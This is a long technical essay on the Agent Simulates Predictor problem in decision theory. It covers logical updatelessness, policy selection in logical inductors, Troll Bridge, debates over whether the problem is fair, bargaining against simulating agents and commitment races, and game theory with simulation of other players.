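An agent that chooses its policy early can get the million in ASP if it does so after its beliefs have become sensible but before it can work out the prediction. Nobody has a general method for finding that moment. Choosing early also matters outside ASP, because agents can lose by acting on other facts they have calculated, and they still need some of those facts when they act.

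### Facts the agent would do better to ignore

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her after heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. CDT and EDT agents refuse, and a UDT agent pays.

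The coin can be replaced with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can treat it like a coin toss. But once an ordinary UDT agent has calculated it, the agent treats the answer like any other theorem and refuses to pay. To keep paying, it needs *logical updatelessness*, which means not letting certain facts it learns by calculation, such as the prediction in ASP, change its choice.

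Garrabrant's second obstacle is a formal version of this problem for logical inductors. The agent chooses 5 or 10, and there is a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent has already worked out but the predictor hasn't. The agent's utility is

```
U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000
```

where Q is the predictor's probability. So when b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if she thinks it would have taken 5 had b been 0. She is powerful enough to foresee the agent's exploration, which removes the difficulty in Garrabrant's earlier example.

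| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

An agent that updates on b always takes 10. If b is 0, there is no bonus to win, and if b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. On average, it therefore gets less than a fifth of what the best policy would get. An agent that hadn't yet calculated b would want to bind itself to the best policy rather than follow its own decision theory later.

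Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets may have to refuse to answer some questions even when she has nothing to hide, and a poker player who bets only on good hands reveals when she has one.

A UDT agent can go back to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its later prices don't follow from its early ones by ordinary Bayesian updating. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to supply one, but the resulting agent was updateless only about which logical theory it was in. That doesn't help with the digit of π, since every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic gives the same digit. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute, but it requires a logical counterfactual as an input, which FDT lacks.

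### How policy selection works

In Demski's algorithm from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an agent that acts on day n first runs its inductor to a much earlier day, f(n), and uses the prices from that day to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the full list of day-n prices and returns an action.

```
m      = f(n)
best   = argmax over p in Policies(n) of
           E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]
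policy = a random member of Policies(n) if exploring, otherwise best
A(n)   = policy(prices on day n)
```

E_m is the expectation according to the prices on day m. Demski suggests f(n) = log n as an example. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that acts around day 1,000,000 chooses its policy on day 20.

The formula uses an unspecified day x instead of the number n because n may be so long that no sentence containing it is on the market yet. The agent evaluates how well a policy does on any day x whose policy it would choose on day m. The policy can read the actual n when it runs.

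The list of policies grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too fast, most of the policies would be nearly untested, and the market would probably have overrated the one with the highest estimate. Traders can correct this by betting against all the top-rated policies, but only if the list grows slowly enough for them to keep up. Demski didn't work out the right speed, though he thought it quite likely that one exists.

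One policy is to take whichever action has the highest expected utility on day n, so the agent can still behave like the exploring agent when that works best. Another is to look up Garrabrant's bit and take 5 if it is 0 and 10 if it is 1. The agent can choose this policy if the bit is too hard to calculate by day f(n). Committing to a single action that early would get the agent at most 0.055.

### Policy selection in Agent Simulates Predictor

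In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs a market up to day g(n), which is earlier than n. Policy selection wins if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n):

1. On day f(n), the agent can't yet calculate the prediction. It has seen the results of earlier rounds, including trials of randomly chosen policies. The predictor had time to foresee those trials, so the box was full when the agent tried one-boxing and empty when it tried two-boxing. The agent therefore chooses a one-boxing policy.
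2. On day g(n), the predictor has had time to repeat the agent's choice of policy. She sees that it will one-box and fills the opaque box.
3. On day n, the agent can calculate that the box is full. Its policy tells it to one-box anyway, so it gets $1,000,000.

The exploring agent compared its options in step 3, when the contents of the box looked fixed. An agent using policy selection makes the comparison in step 1, when it still expects the prediction to match its policy.

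The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. Under the 95% rule, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95%. It can decide when to two-box by using sentences about its own day-n prices, which the predictor can't foresee on day g(n). An agent that one-boxes 95.1% of the time always finds the box full and averages $1,000,049. Under the proportional rule, each extra percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so its best policy is to always one-box.

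An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay in the termite case, because no policy for answering the letter changes the probability of termites. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n).

A harder case is an agent whose creator ran it only because she predicted from its code that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, planting gains it nothing. So it has to choose its policy before it can infer its own existence, and it can't do that if it starts out with axioms about itself or with sense data.

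### Nothing fixes the right moment

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick". It gives good results in the long run for a suitable f, but the theory has no rule for choosing one.

If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses its policy. Suppose it chooses on day 20 but the predictor's market stops on day 10. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation before choosing, so it expects the same box contents under every policy and two-boxes. A slower-growing f would handle this predictor, but the agent would then rely on worse beliefs. If the agent's prices only became sensible around day 40, using f(n) = log₂ n would mean waiting until about day one trillion to choose policies well.

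Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like ASP at the very beginning and deciding then how to handle them. Demski answered that an inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognize such problems.

Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage, in which the agent would use the market on day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the market on day f(n), and then use that market to decide how to use the one on day n. In the example with logarithms, the agent would make the first decision around day 4. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra stages protect the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge but leave the first decision to a sillier version of the agent.

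Soto also argued that no general solution exists. A market state is too early if it lacks information that the agent should have used, and too late if it includes information that the agent should have ignored. The agent can tell which information to use and which to ignore only if it has already thought about the information or was lucky in its initial beliefs. This argument seems to rule out a choice of f that works for every problem, but some choice may still work well for the problems an agent is likely to face.

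### The Troll Bridge

On one problem, no choice of f seems to help. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the version for policy selection means crossing while exploring. Crossing safely is worth 10, taking another route 5, and getting blown up 0. An agent that always crossed when it wasn't exploring would nearly always get 10. The argument that the agent will refuse to cross uses Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

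1. Suppose that the agent has a proof of P by day f(n).
2. Its prices then value crossing at about 0 and the other route at 5, so the policy it thinks best doesn't cross.
3. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. Once it has found the proof, it crosses only when exploring.

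The proof is self-fulfilling, much like the spurious proofs that lead a proof-based agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, claims that an exploring inductor might stop crossing on the day it finds the proof, even after crossing safely for a long time. A slower f only postpones that day.

This result is less secure than the theorems about proof-based agents. Demski said he hadn't checked his sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, the proof would bankrupt this trader at once. He was less sure about ordinary inductors, whose prices take time to adjust after a proof appears, and agreed that somebody should check.

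People also disagree about whether refusing to cross is a mistake. In the version for a proof-based agent, the bridge blows up only if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought refusing was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe and hence that its axioms are consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming that only a mad player would make the move, she may reject a good move through circular reasoning.

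The reply is stronger against agents that use probabilities. In *Troll Bridge*, an EDT agent refuses to cross even if a safe crossing is worth 10 and an explosion is worth -0.000001. The agent is certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never weighs the small loss against the gain.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of the problem, without the troll, as an argument against Garrabrant's suggestion that proof length might show which logical counterfactuals are correct. So the difficulty isn't specific to policy selection. To avoid silly proofs, agents need exploration, or the rule of taking any action they can prove they won't take, but the troll punishes them for having such a rule.

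### Two rival repairs

Policy selection also locks the agent into its policy, so if the agent later thinks of a better one, it can switch only if the original policy allows it. A clever policy might examine what other policies would do and copy the best. Demski expected it to be provable that a policy wouldn't replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could copy the other's choice instead. But he would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier decisions.

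Wei Dai's UDT2, from *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, gives the agent more freedom by letting it decide how long to think before choosing a program to turn into. Christiano asked whether policy selection added anything. Demski replied that policy selection, unlike UDT2, is precisely defined, and that it is only mostly updateless, with f setting how updateless it is. He didn't know of any problem that policy selection gets right and UDT2 would get wrong.

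UDT2 does not need f to be fixed in advance, but the agent must then use its early beliefs to decide whether to trust those same beliefs. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski points out that these beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, or the agent might turn into a bad program almost immediately. Logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs this early. Demski also notes that a policy-selection agent can choose a policy of waiting, so the two proposals differ less than they first seem.

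*Asymptotic decision theory* takes a different approach, which the LessWrong contributor Diffractor explains in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. The agent considers several *embedders*, which are ways of plugging a strategy into a problem to see what payoff results. In ASP, a suitable embedder plugs the strategy into both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice, so one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. Diffractor says the theory gets ASP right and doesn't need exploration.

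The theory's weakness is that the agent chooses among embedders optimistically. If pressing a button gives it an electric shock, there is always an embedder on which the next press will turn out well, so it keeps pressing. The theory also optimizes each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle sequences of choices. Demski thought that policy selection still succeeded on ASP but avoided the theory's bad results in games. The early market takes the place of the embedder, because an agent that doesn't yet know the prediction can believe that the prediction will match its policy.

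### Doubts about being updateless at all

By 2019 Demski doubted the aim as well as the method. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which makes it hard to specify how agents should think if they are not supposed to update. His main worry was games between updateless agents. Each has to choose its policy without using what it could learn about the others, and two agents that set aside everything they have learned may not start from the same beliefs. He suspected that agents need to learn from similar situations in order to coordinate.

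This problem doesn't arise when the predictor only wants to be right, so it doesn't show that one-boxing in ASP is wrong. But it makes logical updatelessness less attractive as a general principle. Demski still thought agents should be updateless about observations and was uncomfortable treating calculations differently. He suggested building agents that learn to act updatelessly when doing so benefits them.

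One reader of Demski's post denied that other players could exploit an agent because it thinks more. His own version of UDT, playing Chicken, swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another reader asked how he would play against this agent if it could simulate him, and said that he wouldn't swerve, since the agent would foresee this and swerve itself. The first reader conceded that he could also refuse to swerve. Because he assumed that PA was consistent, he could predict the agent better than it could predict itself. The same thing happens in the formal models of ASP, where the weaker searcher has the stronger axioms and the other agent has to adapt to its choice.

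*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that agents face an unavoidable trade-off between using information and benefiting from ignoring it. Calculating a digit of π may be useful in many situations, but an agent that lets its choices depend on the digit can no longer get the $45 from counterfactual mugging. The agent can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

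Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn any fact and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as scared of information. The agent must still decide which facts its actions should depend on. It has to decide this from its initial beliefs, and agents with different initial beliefs will reach different answers.

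Yudkowsky is right that in ASP the agent can calculate the prediction and still one-box. But its past self must have understood the predictor well enough to want it to one-box, so his reply doesn't remove the need to choose f.

Another reader of Soto's post proposed updating on all calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still one-boxes in ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem, and it loses only in cases like counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, which the reader expected to be rare. The agent might be able to bind itself in advance for such cases, for instance by building another agent. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also pointed out that the agent would have to decide how to bind itself before it had thought much. The reader accepted that the agent would sometimes lose.

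This proposal is clear, but it draws the line where UDT already draws it in Drescher's argument, so the agent still takes both boxes in ASP.

### What a better starting point would need

More recent work tries to make the agent's early beliefs less important. Demski and colleagues call the initial beliefs of a logical inductor "terrible", since they can be almost anything. They want an agent that acts on its later calculations unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one.

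Suppose first that the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses. If the probability of heads given those tosses is h, a policy of paying costs 10h dollars on average and gains 100 × (1 − h) dollars. The agent should pay if h is below 10/11, so it should use the evidence from the tosses.

Now suppose the predictor gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen. If a sequence comes up with probability q, paying after it costs at most 10q dollars on average. Paying also raises the predictor's chance of giving the $100 by q, which is worth 50q dollars because tails has an overall probability of 1/2. So the agent should pay even if every practice toss came up heads.

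UDT gets both cases right because it uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat calculations the same way. Such an agent could use most of its later calculations in ASP and ignore only the prediction, without anyone having to choose an f that separates the two.

They don't yet know how to build one. It isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, so they treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that describes all of an inductor's prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat's *Bayesian logical induction* adds rules for these very long sentences, so that changes in the inductor's prices count as ordinary Bayesian updates. The agent must also extend what it knows about the consequences of its actions to the long sentences. Soto's proposed rule for this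 is that an agent confident of a general statement should be about as confident of each instance, however long.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such rules would let a version of UDT work for agents that are uncertain about their own calculations. In an earlier attempt in 2023, Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT, but *Understanding Trust* calls it "not a very good one".

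## Is the problem a fair test of a decision theory?

No theory can win in every decision problem, because someone can always design a problem that punishes agents for following that theory. If Agent Simulates Predictor is such a problem, FDT and UDT may not need repair. People who have worked on it disagree about whether it is, partly because they define "fair" differently. But a closely related bargaining game gives a practical reason to care about the problem even if it is unfair.

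### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate unfairness with a theory that tells agents to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but it does well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. Defenders of CDT have made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. They say it rewards irrational people, so the fact that one-boxers leave richer doesn't make one-boxing right.

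Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor responds to how an agent reaches its decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the decision is. Anyone who predictably one-boxes gets the million, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for being disposed to two-box in some other problem.

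The Alignment Forum's *fair problem class* page gives a slightly broader definition, in which payoffs can depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes counts as fair only under this broader definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the box turns out to be empty.

Neither definition is precise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine somebody who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on the action, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. They think a CDT agent should have to play against a copy of itself instead, but they don't know a general way to make unfair problems like this one fair.

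They also wrote that they hadn't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival theory. If ASP is fair and FDT two-boxes in it, ASP would be such a problem, because FDT would lose to a theory that recommends one-boxing regardless of the prediction.

Fairness matters less to people who don't judge decision theories by their results. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls two-boxing rational in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, although most two-boxers leave with $1,000 and almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million. On his view, losing money in ASP doesn't show that an agent chose irrationally, so he has no need to call the problem unfair.

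### Leong's objection

In 2018 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether ASP is fair. He agreed that Newcomb's problem is fair. But in ASP, the predictor can be sure of predicting the agent correctly only if the agent's algorithm isn't too complex. The payoff therefore seems to depend on the agent's algorithm as well as its choice.

For example, suppose one program one-boxes immediately. Another spends 10^200 steps on a calculation and one-boxes if the result is even, which it is. The predictor can foresee what the first program will do but not what the second will do, and she leaves the opaque box empty when she isn't sure. Both programs one-box, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, this is unfair to the second program.

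The same complaint doesn't apply to Drescher's agent, though. The predictor correctly predicts that it will two-box, so it gets the $1,000 that any two-boxer gets from an accurate predictor. The complexity of its reasoning would cost it money only if it one-boxed and the predictor couldn't foresee that. So Leong's argument shows that ASP falls outside the class of fair problems, but it does little to excuse the agent's actual loss.

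Leong used "fair problem" to mean, roughly, one from a class in which it should be possible to get the best result every time. His intuition was that a theory that did well on ASP would have to do badly on something else. He wasn't arguing that people should ignore ASP, and said that life is often unfair and we have to do the best we can.

### Other definitions of fairness

Slepnev agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair "in spirit". He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he considered basically equivalent:

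- games for a single player, drawn as a tree of choices and chance events with payoffs at the ends
- world programs that can use a halting oracle
- formulas in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what can be proved

ASP doesn't translate into any of them. He hadn't found a class of fair problems that consists of ordinary programs without oracles, and he left this as an open question.

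Another contributor's attempt to draw ASP as a tree shows what the problem leaves unspecified. The agent can be in one of two situations, depending on whether the predictor has predicted one-boxing or two-boxing. If the agent would do the same thing in both, she predicts that action. But the problem doesn't specify what she predicts if the agent would copy her prediction or do the opposite. The contributor gave these two cases unknown probabilities, x and y, of a one-boxing prediction, and guessed that both were meant to be 0.

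With that guess, the copying policy gets $1,000 and the opposite policy gets nothing. One-boxing in both situations gets $1,000,000, so an updateless agent that had this tree would choose that policy. The tree makes ASP easy because whoever draws it has already decided how the predictor responds to each policy. An agent that starts from the predictor's source code has to work out those responses itself, much as FDT has to obtain its graph.

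Jessica Taylor disagreed with Slepnev, saying that some formal notions of fairness, such as the one in asymptotic decision theory, include ASP. She imagined a long sequence of ASP problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor, and both it and the agent know what happened in all the earlier problems. If the agent keeps following some policy, the predictor eventually learns to expect it, whatever the agent's source code. The payoffs then depend only on the policy, so the problem is fair.

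This is a good defence of the repeated problem, which Demski used to test policy selection. It works less well when an agent meets the predictor only once, since an inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run.

Wei Dai questioned the need for a class of fair problems that excludes ASP. He suggested calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem, and he thought ASP does because it resembles bargaining. He also thought ASP was probably solvable. Suppose one theory does well on problems like ASP and badly on others, and a second theory does the reverse. An agent following a third theory could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the better of the two. The third theory would do well on both kinds, so a good theory ought to exist.

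Leong replied that studying limited classes of problems had been productive, since one class led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory. He had also begun to think that some rewards based on an agent's internal workings could count as fair.

Wei Dai's argument makes it premature to dismiss ASP, but the third theory would be hard to build. An agent using it has to recognize the problem without letting the prediction influence its choice, and the predictor has to foresee which theory the agent will use. The same difficulties make it hard to choose the right moment for policy selection.

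Programs also respond to each other's code in practice. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, described a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's source code. Many entrants wrote programs that looked for a string of characters meaning "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and otherwise defected. Filan doubted that this quite made sense, but thought such simple tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. A program that would have cooperated but lacked the string would have had as much reason to complain as an agent that failed to follow the alphabet.

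### Are different agents facing the same problem?

In the comments on cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vladimir Nesov gave a different reason to doubt that ASP tests anything. He thought the set-up in effect gives the UDT agent a rock with "two-boxing" written on it in place of a predictor, while a human who wins the million has a rock with "one-boxing" written on it. The human and the agent face unrelated problems, so the human's success doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

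Drescher replied that the prediction indeed doesn't depend on the agent's choice in the sense that UDT uses. But the question is whether that is the right sense, and UDT's use of it doesn't settle that. Wei Dai returned to the thread thirteen years later and denied that the predictor is like a rock, because the predictor reaches her prediction by reasoning about how UDT works.

Wei Dai is right about the predictor, so it is reasonable to compare how well different programs do against it. But the comparison doesn't settle what an agent should do once it has worked out the prediction.

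### Does the agent two-box because it is impatient?

Demski discussed a repeated version of ASP with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents. In this version, the predictor starts with a fixed or random guess and improves by watching what the agent does. An agent that one-boxes gives up $1,000 now in return for more favorable predictions later.

Kosoy argued that an agent that cares very little about the future should two-box, because doing so satisfies its preference for money now. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing today costs the agent $1,000 and gains it $1,000,000 in the next round. Two-boxing is then better only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today, which would be a very unusual preference.

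Demski accepted this for a predictor who learns only from past rounds. But suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before the first round. The predictor may then get even the first round right, by working through similar problems in her head and learning from them. If the agent were the sort that one-boxes, it would get more money in the first round too, so its impatience can't explain why it two-boxes.

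He also pointed out that the argument from future rewards fails if the agent knows which round is the last. The agent has no future rewards to protect in that round, so it two-boxes. If the predictor can predict this, one-boxing in the second-to-last round doesn't improve her final prediction, so the agent two-boxes then as well. The same reasoning can lead the agent to two-box in many of the earlier rounds.

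Kosoy doubted that the agent could be much more powerful than a predictor who is right from the start, because the agent could then calculate her prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. It might learn this by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it would also learn that they fill the box for agents that one-box.

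They came closer to agreeing when Demski suggested treating a decision as a process over time. The agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems, and might notice that deciding early sometimes gives a better result. If it noticed too late, two-boxing might be the best it could do.

Kosoy thought this sounded reasonable and sketched a way to do it. Her agent is connected to a computer on which it can run any program, and the predictor sees its state at the start of each round. The predictor can simulate the agent if it doesn't run programs that are too expensive for her, and otherwise she may get it wrong. Kosoy described the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating corresponds to one-boxing. Two hypotheses are available to the agent:

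1. If it runs nothing expensive and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate. This guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation.
2. The predictor's choice is a particular function of the agent's starting state. This describes the predictor exactly, but it doesn't say what that state will be, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection.

The agent follows the hypothesis with the better guarantee, so over many rounds it learns to cooperate and can win even when it knows exactly how the predictor works.

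Discounting can therefore excuse two-boxing when the predictor learns only from the agent's past choices. In Drescher's problem, the predictor bases her prediction on the agent's program before the agent has made any choices, so this excuse doesn't apply.

### Bargaining with a stronger player

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

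The human doesn't know much about UDT, but has heard that it predicts people very well. So the human writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does, and it writes 1 because that will get it $1, while 0 or anything above 1 will get it nothing. The human gets $9 by reasoning in general terms, while the agent's exact prediction leads it to accept $1. Two equally capable players might have written 5 each.

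It is unclear who invented the game. Soares and Fallenstein credit Slepnev (2011), but Wei Dai couldn't find it there, and believes he was the first to present it as a game that UDT handles badly. According to a comment on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apparently by Slepnev, the citation refers to his post on ASP, which formally models Drescher's problem. The citation therefore looks like a mistake. Slepnev had listed a version of the game among UDT's open problems in November 2010, under the name "the stupid winner paradox". Wei Dai also believes Drescher derived ASP from this game, although Drescher mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma.

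The post that contains this comment simplifies the game by limiting the numbers to 3 and considering only the choice between writing 1 and writing 2:

| | Strong player writes 1 | Strong player writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak player writes 1** | $1 each | $1 for weak, $2 for strong |
| **Weak player writes 2** | $2 for weak, $1 for strong | Nothing for either |

The strong player doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability p and chooses the best response to its prediction, the weak player gets an average of 2p dollars by writing 2 and always gets $1 by writing 1, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above 50%.

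Readers pointed out that the game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects the other to write 2 does best to write 1. One reader said that the outcome would be the same if the weak player showed its number and left the room. Another objected that both players are predicting each other, since the human correctly expects the agent to write 1. Both do predict, but only the agent adjusts its number to the human's actual choice.

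### What it costs to refuse

The strong player could refuse to give in, for example by always writing 5. The result depends on whether the weak player knows about this policy and adapts to it:

| Strong player's policy | Payoff against a player who adapts | Payoff against a player who always writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | $1 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | $5 | $0 |

Refusing costs the strong player $1 against an opponent who writes 9 regardless, and earns it an extra $4 against one who adapts. So refusing pays on average if more than one in five opponents would adapt.

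The strong player doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose it accepts a demand for $9 with probability 0.55. A player who writes 9 then gets an average of $4.95, which is less than the $5 each player gets when both write 5. Against an opponent who writes 9 anyway, this policy costs the strong player an average of 45 cents, while always refusing would cost it $1.

One reader of the Soares and Fallenstein example argued that a properly updateless agent would refuse to write 1, because it would be better off as the kind of agent that doesn't give in. The reply was that a proof-based UDT agent does write 1, and that the challenge is to write an algorithm that reasons the way the reader wants. Such an algorithm would have to determine whether the other player wrote 9 because it expected the agent to give in, since refusing achieves nothing against a machine that prints 9 whatever anyone else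 does.

ASP offers a larger reward for firmness. An agent that one-boxes regardless of the prediction risks $1,000 to get $1,000,000, and a predictor who only wants to be right will predict one-boxing if she can foresee it.

### Commitment races

The human wins the bargaining game because the agent responds to what the human does. If both players understand this, each has a reason to commit to 9 before finding out what the other has done, because a player who discovers that the other has already committed to 9 does best to write 1. This competition to commit first is called a *commitment race*, and if both players commit to 9, they both get nothing.

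A commitment race can happen even if neither player moves earlier in time. A powerful player may learn that its opponent has committed just by thinking for long enough, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought much. But it may not yet know whether the other player will give in, or even what the game is. Policy selection requires an agent to know enough about the world before it chooses a policy, and a commitment race encourages it to choose before it knows enough.

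A player can also commit to a more modest number. If both players commit to 5, they get $5 each. But if one thinks a fair share is $5 and the other thinks it is $6, their numbers add up to 11 and they get nothing, even though neither was trying to exploit the other. Demski has a similar worry about games between updateless agents.

### When the power to simulate helps

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. They look for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The simulation is always accurate, the simulated player can't tell whether it is happening, and a player who simulates always makes the best response to what it finds.

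In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and it gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so she walks away.

Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant. There is a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. Her expected gain is the same either way:

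- If she simulates, she makes $18,000 with probability 0.93 and loses $7,000 with probability 0.07, for an average of $16,250.
- If she trusts blindly, she makes $25,000 with probability 0.93 and loses $100,000 with probability 0.07, which also averages $16,250.

Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and would get the same on average by defecting (1/6 × $150,000). Both players are therefore better off than if Alice had walked away, although her walking away is still an equilibrium.

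Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. Under a mild condition about ties, if simulating the untrusted player lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game.

But the ability to simulate can also harm the player who has it. They give this example, where the first number in each cell is the simulator's payoff and the second is the other player's:

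| | Other player chooses L | Other player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses L, because L is better whatever the simulator does. The simulator chooses D and gets 2. If the simulator is sure to simulate the other player, the other player does better with R, because the simulator's best response to R is U, which gives the other player 2, while its best response to L is D, which gives the other player 1. The simulator then gets 1 instead of 2.

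The result depends on whether the simulator can choose not to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating is free or costs something, any equilibrium of the original game where neither player randomizes is still an equilibrium when simulation is an option. In the bargaining game, it is therefore still an equilibrium for both players to write 5 and the strong player not to simulate. But if someone pays the strong player to simulate, simulating is always its best option, so the weak player in effect moves first and can safely write 9.

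The agent in Drescher's argument is similar to this second kind of simulator, because it always works out the prediction and acts on it. Nesov has said he now prefers a version of ASP in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, or can do so without using the result in any particular way.

Who gains or loses from simulation depends on the game. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when one tries to guess the other's number, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the other player. In other games, simulation can hurt both. Suppose two people could start a business that would be worth 100 to each, but one of them has to protect the profits with a four-letter password. There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, so the partner normally wouldn't try to steal the money. If the partner can simulate the choice of password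 with little computation, the theft becomes easy. The other person foresees this and refuses to start the business.

No simple rule covers all of these cases. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation would lead to an outcome at least as good for both players as every original equilibrium, so probably no efficient method works for every game. The question is much easier to answer when simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff only slightly and the payoffs have no special pattern, such as ties.

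These results assume that a simulator always makes the best response to what it learns, so they don't settle whether a strong player should refuse an unfair demand. Kovařík and colleagues call this a limitation and say it would be worth relaxing. An agent that simulated its opponent and still insisted on $5 would violate this assumption, as would one that simulated the predictor in ASP and left the $1,000 behind.

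## Does functional decision theory itself take both boxes?

The programs that lose in ASP try to prove "if I one-box, I get $0" as a statement of ordinary logic. FDT treats it as a logical counterfactual and doesn't specify what makes such a claim true. So the theorems about these programs don't establish what an FDT agent would do. The programs might lose only because ordinary logic is a poor way to interpret "if" here, as it clearly is in a much simpler problem.

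### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

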